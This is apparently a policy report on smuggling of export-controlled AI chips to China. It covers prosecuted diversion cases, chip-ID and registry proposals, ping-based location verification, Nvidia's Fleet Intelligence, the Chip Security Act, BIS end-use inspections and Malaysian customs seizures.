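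In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors say he and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, gave false documents about the users and destinations, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months.

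Lui is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. EarthMade was a reseller, so its owner could approve his own sales and had no compliance department to deceive. To the server maker, though, he was an outside customer, and nobody has publicly accused the maker's staff. One of the alleged orders was for 27 servers at $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Epoch AI's list from April could not include the case, and adding it would raise its total of alleged diversions by perhaps 3 percent.

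In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small Californian company called ALX Solutions, with exporting AI chips to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX for the goods, but companies in Hong Kong and China had sent it money.

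The scheme allegedly deceived the export authorities, through a false label, more than it deceived whoever supplied the chips. The supplier would not have seen ALX's bank account, and a bank would not have seen the shipping labels. The scheme involved about 1,600 chips according to Epoch AI's table, few enough that an insider would have added cost and risk for little benefit.

Both of Zheng, Kelly and English's orders for 1,250 servers failed, so Epoch AI leaves them out. In January 2024, English paid more than $20 million towards the first order and asked the server company to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email about the compliance review. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list of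 recipients.

An insider at the server company could have warned them against such an obvious mistake. But the chip maker then did its own review and could not verify the Thai user, so they would also have needed help at the chip maker or a more convincing front company.

A convincing front company can be enough to divert chips without an insider's help. Grunewald and Fist describe a Malaysian broker who helped a Chinese company buy about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. He set up a shell company with a website, rented space in a data centre, and kept the chips there for some weeks in case Nvidia inspected them. According to Epoch AI, the order was large enough to require an inspection. The chips then went to China, and the reporting mentions no help from Nvidia or the seller.

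Outside buyers can therefore divert thousands of chips without an insider, though an insider may help them divert more chips, faster. The Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted $510 million of servers in about three weeks, while Hsu and his associates exported or tried to export $160 million of chips in about eight months. But this comparison rests on one insider case and a handful of others, and Megaspeed could be a counterexample. If most of its missing chips went to China, a large cloud company can divert about as much as Supermicro's insiders allegedly did, with no known accomplice at its suppliers.

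### Why no estimate isolates theft of surplus

None of Epoch AI's twelve cases is a theft from a factory or warehouse. Its method scales up known cases by dividing by a detection rate, so a kind of diversion with no known cases adds nothing to the estimate, whatever the rate.

Both routes in the CNAS model begin with a purchase, so the model could account for theft only through the 5 percent chance that its framework is wrong, which Grunewald and Fist represent as random noise.

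The resale estimate should include stolen surplus chips sold in China, because it counts a vendor's stock regardless of how the vendor got it. But reporters who see a box of H100s in Shenzhen usually cannot tell whether a shell company bought them or a worker took them from a packaging plant. The estimate would not include chips that thieves sold outside China.

The resale median is about 170,000 H100-equivalents higher than the diversion median. Epoch AI attributes the higher figure to the long tail of its vendor model, and the two intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of how many chips left without a sale.

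The listings for individual cards are slightly more suggestive of diversion by insiders. Grunewald and Fist also note that Chinese retailers advertise servers from Chinese manufacturers with banned Nvidia chips inside, so some chips probably enter China outside complete American or Taiwanese servers. Stolen surplus would often be shipped as individual cards, but so would cards from an ordinary reseller or parts from a dismantled server.

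To tell theft from false sales, an investigator would need the serial numbers of chips found in China and the maker's record of what happened to each one. A serial number that matched an invoice would point to a diverted sale. Theft of surplus production would be much more likely if the maker had recorded the chip as scrapped or had no record of finishing it.

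## Chip identities, registries and location checks

An investigator who obtained a smuggled accelerator in Shenzhen could identify it from the chip instead of relying on its sticker. Naci Cankaya writes in the blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that all modern processors carry a unique number in the silicon. This chip ID could link the accelerator to the factory's production record, and a registry of owners could show who was last supposed to have it. Location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is after its sale, might have shown months earlier that the accelerator had left its declared country.

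Chip IDs are already in use, and Nvidia has begun to deploy location verification. No government appears to run a registry of AI chips and their owners, so the registry is still a proposal.

### The number inside a chip

The usual chip ID is the ECID (electronic chip ID), which follows the IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard. It typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. An ID might stand for lot 4182, wafer 17, column 5, row 3, which only one die can come from.

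The foundry writes the ID at wafer test, before packaging, by blowing fuses in the die. Each blown fuse permanently changes a 0 to a 1. Suppose five fuses hold the wafer number 17, which is 10001 in binary. Blowing one more could turn it into 19 (10011), but no electrical signal could turn it into 16 (10000). An altered ID would probably either match no real die or duplicate another die's ID, and a complete production record would expose both problems.

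Writing an arbitrary new ID would require removing the chip's package and rebuilding part of the circuit with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. A spy agency might do this for one chip, but it makes little sense for someone with a thousand chips to sell. Cankaya says laboratories can look for signs of repackaging afterwards, though he found no published work that uses one of his suggested chemical tests for this purpose.

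To read the ID, an inspector connects a standard adapter to test pins on the circuit board. The inspector has to open the server but not the chip's package.

However, a chip ID is not secret, and anyone who knows it could build a device that reports it, so a remote check needs better proof. Recent Nvidia accelerators can provide this through attestation, in which the chip signs a message with a secret key stored inside it.

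A B200 contains two processor dies and therefore presumably two IDs. Somebody has to record which package each die went into, which board each package went onto and which server each board went into. Without those records, an investigator could use an ID to trace a die to a wafer in Taiwan but not to a customer.

### A fingerprint of TSMC's record

Cankaya infers from normal manufacturing practice that TSMC "in all likelihood" has a record of every AI chip it has made. This claim is more cautious than the title of his paper, and TSMC does not seem to have confirmed that a complete record exists. He wants the company to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that any later change could be detected.

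In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC trade secrets. Cankaya reasons that staff who can photograph confidential process data might also be able to alter production records to help smugglers, but he gives no example of anyone doing so.

The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree. This uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short code. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the data. With four chips, TSMC would do the following:

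1. Calculate a code for each chip's entry in the record. Call these codes A, B, C and D.
2. Join A to B and calculate a new code, AB. Do the same with C and D to get CD.
3. Join AB to CD and calculate a final code, ABCD, known as the root.
4. Publish the root and keep everything else private.

If an employee later edits the third chip's entry, code C changes, which changes CD and then the root. The new root no longer matches the one TSMC published. Deleting the entry has the same effect.

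TSMC could also prove that the third chip was in the record without revealing the other three. It would give an inspector that chip's entry and the codes D and AB. The inspector would calculate C from the entry, then CD, then the root, and compare it with the published root. For a record of a million chips, this proof would need only about 20 codes. Chip IDs follow a predictable pattern, so someone who saw code D might be able to guess which chip it stood for. To prevent this, TSMC should mix a secret random number into each entry.

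Under Cankaya's proposal, TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without saying how large the batch was. He says this would cost practically nothing. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses the same structure and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

TSMC would still need secure backups, because a root can prove that a record has changed but cannot restore a deleted entry. More importantly, a root cannot show whether the record was true when staff entered it. If a test engineer understates the yield before TSMC publishes the root, checks against the root will not reveal the false figure.

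Even a false record might later help expose diversion, provided somebody finds one of the diverted chips. In the earlier yield example, a full record would list the 600 hidden dies among the failures. If one of them turned up in a working server, its ID would contradict the record, and the engineer could no longer correct the entry.

Cankaya considers a falsified original record "somewhat contrived" because he is thinking mainly of secret government AI projects, and a government would have had to hide chips before it had much reason to want hidden chips. This argument is weaker for theft, since a thief could falsify the entry the same day they took the die.

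### What a registry would record

The production record shows which chips exist, and a registry would also show who has them. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a short memo, proposes that BIS require manufacturers to register chips and owners to report transfers. Cankaya describes a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when handing it over, creating a chain of signatures from the factory to the data centre.

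Both sides of a sale should report it. If only the seller did, it could name a buyer that never received the goods. If only the buyer did, a smuggler could simply say nothing. A workable registry would need entries roughly like these:

| Event | Who reports it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry and packager | Die IDs and the package that contains them |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Which packages are in which server |
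| Sale or loan | Both sides | New holder, address and any return date |
| Return | Customer and recipient | IDs read again on arrival |
| Repair | Repairer | ID of the chip removed and of the chip fitted |
| Scrap | Owner and an independent witness | ID read before destruction |
| Theft or loss | Last holder | Date and circumstances |

Finding gaps would then be mostly subtraction. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 accelerators. Owners confirm that they have 9,100, sellers have 600 in stock, and witnesses saw 240 destroyed. That leaves 60 unaccounted for, and the registry would show the last confirmed holder of each one.

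Repairs would be the most tedious part of keeping a registry. When an engineer replaces a faulty accelerator, the server's label stays the same but its contents change, and if nobody reports the swap, an honest data centre will appear to have lost a chip. Records of repairs would also help to expose the fictitious "warranty replacement" described earlier. But a dead chip's ID may be unreadable, and the repairer would then have to rely on the printed serial number, which is easier to fake.

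Resale is another difficulty because a chip may change hands several times and some of its sellers may close. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that one body be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location through every sale. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

A pass-through company would readily confirm that it had received its servers, and the registry would correctly list it as their owner. If the company then passed the servers on, the entry would stay the same until somebody checked whether it still had them.

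### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location, called a "landmark", pings the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways:

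*200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km*

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

A smuggler in Shenzhen can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Passing the message through a computer in Kuala Lumpur only adds time. However, a slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. A delay of 40 milliseconds would show only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. The server should therefore try several times and use the fastest reply.

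Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Some engineers prefer a third method, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, this shows whether machines have been separated without revealing exactly where they are.

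CSET puts the accuracy of timing checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles of fibre adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. That accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. For instance, anyone who copied a chip's secret key could have another computer respond in its place.

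Public testing has been limited. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The most important test would involve thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat, and no such trial appears to have been published.

CSET has also compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on paper, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result comes from a model, however,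 and nobody knows how many smugglers would find a way to defeat the pings. CSET recommends using inspections to follow up leads from pings.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has built location verification software. It first demonstrated the feature privately as an optional update that used signal delay and its chips' security functions, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The company publicly presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor performance, temperature and power use.

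The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

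Nvidia's location-check requirement is a substantial change because the service had been largely voluntary, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes, and smugglers would not have opted in. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only on the two newer ones. This excludes the Hopper-generation H100 and H200, which Epoch AI thinks made up most of the chips smuggled to China in 2024. The limit seems to come from the product rather than the hardware, since the public demonstration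 used H100s.

The requirement also applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign buyer. It might not cover a buyer like Flying Tiger, the company in the Keelung case, which said it wanted its servers for its own use.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency.

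Its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. As of 9 December, the act was close to becoming law but not yet in force.

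The committee's March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The original deadline was 180 days. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Negotiators may have changed these details since March.

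The act does not necessarily require pings. In the U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the acceptable mechanisms include periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their own chips, and ping-based checks. The Commerce Department would decide what to accept. This choice matters for insider diversion because the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled an on-site audit with dummies, so a rule that accepted a similar audit would add little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare.

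The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its own requirement for neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that checks on its newer chips are infeasible.

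### What each design would catch

The table sets the three designs against four ways of losing track of a chip. It assumes that each one works as intended.

| Situation | Chip ID and published fingerprint | Registry | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded die | When somebody finds the chip and reads its ID | If somebody tries to register it | No, because it is on nobody's list |
| Stolen boxed server | When police recover it | When the owner reports the theft | When it misses a check or a thief connects it |
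| Dummy server | When an inspector tries to read an ID from the hardware | No | At the first check, because a dummy cannot answer |
| False end user cleared by an insider | No, but the ID helps to trace a chip found later | Not at the sale, but it shows who last held a chip found later | At the first check after the chip leaves, if it leaves |

An unrecorded die is the hardest case for chip identities, registries and location checks, because it has no listed owner to question and no expected location. The best chance of finding one might be a warranty claim or an investigator's purchase, and neither is likely soon after the theft.

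A stolen server still in its box is switched off and cannot answer a ping, so the customer will usually notice the missing delivery before a location check could reveal the theft. Trackers hidden in the packaging are more useful during the journey. American authorities have secretly put them in selected shipments of AI chips, according to *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters story in Harapan Daily. The registry would help later, by warning an honest buyer that the server was stolen.

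Location checks would have been most useful against the dummy servers. The $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025, about three months before Supermicro's audit. With monthly checks, Supermicro could have known by mid-June that thousands of accelerators were not responding. But Company-1 could have replied that the servers were still in storage, as it was already claiming, so the checks would need a rule requiring customers to switch their servers on by a certain date or let somebody test them.

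The Keelung case would have been a slightly harder test, because Taiwan is close to mainland China. Fuzhou is about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a signal from Taipei would need at least 2.5 milliseconds for the round trip through fibre. A chip in a Taipei data centre should be able to respond faster than that. If Supermicro had required a response that fast from the first two servers before releasing the next 64, it might have discovered the problem early, provided those two had already left Taiwan.

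Location checks would not reveal a problem if the false end user kept the chips in the declared data centre and rented them to a Chinese company, because a ping shows roughly where a chip is but not who is using it.

Insiders could also interfere with the location checks. Somebody has to enter each chip's intended location and decide whether to accept an excuse for a missed reply. If a sales manager who vouched for the customer can do either, a warning may never reach anyone else. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, because a company with an interest in the sale should not be checking it.

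### Objections and replies

Chinese regulators asked Nvidia about its software because they feared that location verification could be used to monitor customers, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Supporters reply that a ping reveals only an approximate location and none of the data on the chip. This is a good answer for a simple ping but less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends performance and other readings to a cloud service. A customer could reasonably ask for a version that reports only the chip's identity and location.

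Critics also worry that tracking would give hackers or governments a way into the chips. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, answers that the act "explicitly forbids" these. But the passage it quotes says only that the act must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which would not stop a company from adding one. Any new software can also have flaws, although timing checks do not need the power to switch a chip off.

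Cost seems to be a smaller problem. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the top figure would buy only 300 to 400 B200s. Investigating false alarms could cost more than the servers. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

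Some chips never connect to the internet, for instance because their owners handle secret data. Pings cannot reach these chips, so somebody would have to check them in person. The July 2025 draft of the act accepts such on-site audits. But a diverter could falsely claim that missing chips were offline, so an owner should have to declare chips as offline before delivery and accept inspections as a condition of the sale.

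Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated installations. But the main proposals do not need it, because a check every few weeks would be enough to notice that a rack had moved from Malaysia to China.

The last objection is that foreign customers may avoid American chips that come with tracking and buy from Huawei instead. Supporters expect tracking to help sales. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use location reports to prove they had not diverted their chips, which would make it easier to comply with export controls. The US government might then allow more sales. Neither side has much evidence yet, but Nvidia's new requirement should provide some. As long as Nvidia cannot make enough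 chips to fill its orders, a customer that refuses the software will probably lose its place in the queue to one that accepts it.

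## Inspections, customs seizures and penalties

Until location checks are common, a government usually has to send someone to see where an AI server has gone. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, describes two kinds: pre-licence checks, before BIS allows an export, and post-shipment verifications, after the goods have left the United States.

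The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. That is unfortunate because BIS has the most power over a customer while it can still refuse the licence. The November 2026 licensing rule for Southeast Asia should lead to more pre-shipment checks if BIS has the staff to do them.

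### What happens in an end-use check

The Commerce Department's internal watchdog sets out the procedure in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026):

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and customers.
2. The specialist tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. An officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the foreign government.
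3. The officer goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result within five days, and a supervisor approves the rating.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on a watch list and either opens an investigative lead or nominates the company for a public list of unverified buyers.

A "favourable" rating means the customer is using the goods as the rules require, while an "unfavourable" rating means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for instance because nobody could find the company.

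The audit mentions no standard notice period. Some notice is hard to avoid, since an American officer needs permission to enter a warehouse in Thailand. But notice gives a diverter time to prepare, as allegedly happened with the staged inspection in the Supermicro case. Telling only the host government would help if it kept the date secret.

Even an honest inspection goes out of date quickly. If an officer picks 50 of a customer's 1,000 servers at random and finds them all working, the officer can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 60 are missing that day. A week later the customer could ship all 1,000 elsewhere, and the favourable rating would still be in BIS's files. The Malaysian broker who kept 2,400 H100s in a rented data centre for some weeks, in case Nvidia inspected them, could have passed this kind of check without using dummy servers.

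### Staff, budget and the volume of exports

BIS has grown and is seeking to grow much more. The table draws on the July testimony of the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, published as *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), and on Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The 2025 enforcement budget comes from the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, and the number of officers abroad that year comes from the findings of a bill on congress.wiki.

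| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | – | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

The 2025 figure for officials abroad counts only export control officers, so part of the increase to 25 may come from a difference in definition. Gerut reports that Congress has also funded new posts, including officers for Taiwan and Finland.

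Officers abroad did about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks. If there were 11 of them, each averaged around 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. An officer on that schedule probably could not spend two days testing servers in one warehouse.

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads have an incentive to ask for more money, but the workload supports his claim. It is less clear whether 65 officials would be enough. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one year at a time.

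The 1,840 checks cover all the goods BIS controls, including aircraft parts and firearms. The House records described earlier list approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China in about six months. If BIS had used every check on those chips, each check would have had to cover nearly 480. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports the House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement that Nvidia "sold" companies linked to China's military at least as many chips as the records list. But the records list the chips as approved but not shipped, so they are better evidence of what BIS allowed than of what it later had to monitor.

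Chips per check is a rather harsh measure, though, because AI chips are concentrated in a few places. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000, and one team could visit its sites. A few hundred well-chosen visits a year might cover most of the large foreign data centres in the riskier countries, so which sites BIS chooses matters at least as much as how many checks it makes.

### What the inspector general found

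The inspector general's audit, published in May 2026, examined how BIS chooses targets and what it does with the results. It covered goods that might end up in Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, not AI chips, but BIS uses the same procedure and records system for both.

The auditors interviewed eight specialists, one of whom searched transactions up to 12 months old while another went back five years. Most did not say they used the agency's targeting guide, one was not familiar with it, and none prepared a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

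Of 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. They found signs of a violation in under 6 percent of the checks. BIS says that the overall failure rate of almost 20 percent, which includes unverified checks, shows that the checks work, but most of the failures were checks that officers could not complete.

Poor records then weakened the follow-up. In 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined (71 percent), the main system lacked shipping records or other evidence. Specialists found documents elsewhere for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report. The auditors chose to examine every failed check but only 25 successful ones, so the 71 percent mostly describes the cases in which BIS was most likely to need the evidence and is not an estimate for all checks.

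Specialists had not opened an investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. They never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One company was not added for 706 days, during which a licensing officer could have received its application without a warning.

The auditors also criticized BIS for checking less than 1 percent of exported items each year. BIS replied that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its authority or pose little risk. This seems right, and the 1 percent figure is of little use for judging checks on AI chips. BIS also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush. This is less convincing because, as the auditors pointed out, BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks.

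GAO found a related weakness in checks on exported firearms. International Trade Administration staff did some of the checks without guidance from BIS, so BIS could not be sure that they were qualified or impartial. For AI servers, a check by an untrained person might be worse than no check, because a favourable rating based on stickers would make the next order look safer.

### The Malaysian seizure

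Customs officers have an advantage over end-use inspectors because they can open a box before it leaves the country. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts their value at about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), or roughly $407,000 a server.

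The servers were passing through Malaysia from one Asian country to another. The papers described them as electronic components, and the shipper lacked the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025 for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Customs believes a smuggling syndicate chose Malaysia as a stopover to avoid restrictions on the next leg of the journey. A Malaysian firm that arranged the shipment is helping investigators.

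Officers had seized 72 servers in the same zone in June, and those servers also lacked permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that they were labelled "computer components".

Customs suspects the same syndicate of at least five attempts, involving chips worth more than 100 million ringgit in total (AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026)). The June and October seizures add up to about 102 million, so the other attempts were probably small.

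To stop these shipments, the officers had to pick the right boxes out of all the cargo at the airport. The customs director declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the officers had a tip or were looking for names and routes they had learned in June. Once they opened the boxes, recognizing a violation was fairly easy, because a rack server does not look like a carton of components and the shipper either has a permit or does not.

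A more careful diverter would be much harder for customs officers to detect. If a pass-through company imports servers under their real name for a real Malaysian data centre, officers will find no false label or missing permit when the servers arrive. They get another chance to detect the diversion only if the company later exports the servers, possibly under a new description. In the Keelung case, customs officers stopped only part of the last shipment.

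The two Malaysian seizures were worth about $25 million together, less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. This percentage is not a detection rate, because the gap is only a rough guide to smuggling and the seizures and trade records cover different periods. Still, seizures at one airport clearly catch only a small part of a trade that size. No one has publicly alleged that an insider at a chip or server maker was involved in either shipment.

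### Powers in four jurisdictions

The same diverted server can break different laws as it moves, and some of those laws have little to do with chips.

| Jurisdiction | Main legal tools in known cases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export licences that also cover later transfers abroad; fines; up to 20 years in prison | Needs another government's help to inspect or arrest abroad |
| Taiwan | Breach of trust and forgery charges; customs checks | Breaking American export rules is not itself a crime |
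| Singapore | Fraud charges; joint inspections with US officials | Does not enforce American export rules as such |
| Malaysia | Permits for export, transit and transshipment of American AI chips; seizure | Permits do not control who uses a chip inside Malaysia |

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. As in the Keelung case, prosecutors treated the supplier as the victim. A fraud charge works well against an outsider who deceives a seller, but it would be harder to prove if a senior person at the seller had known the truth, because the defence could argue that the company was not deceived.

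Malaysia's permit rule is better suited to prosecuting diversion, because prosecutors need to show only that someone moved the chips without a permit, not that anyone was cheated.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how much the United States relies on its foreign partners. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The statement doesn't give the inspection's result. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list also in June, after the request for records, so it is hard to tell how much Nvidia's own checks contributed to that decision.

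Most of the legal changes in 2026 have been American. The November licensing rule lets BIS review chip exports to Singapore and Malaysia before they ship, so it depends less on local law afterwards. The rule covers five countries, but not Taiwan. A separate rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates was due to take effect on 9 November after a pause, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. It would help against front companies owned by a blacklisted firm, but not against those with no ownership link to their real customer.

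An August 2025 law also requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains. These reports would be much more useful if they gave separate figures for AI chips.

### Criticism of Nvidia and the Senate hearing

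*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported on 2 October that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling. The site inspection in the Keelung case may be an example of such a gap.

On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). In May a company spokesperson had called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective".

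Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that, in his view, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them on to China or was likely to. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips on to China.

A seller can follow the rules and still be deceived by smugglers. But the statement is about what Nvidia believed, and a company that asks few questions will have few suspicions. It is harder for investigators to determine what Nvidia would have learned about its customers if it had looked more closely.

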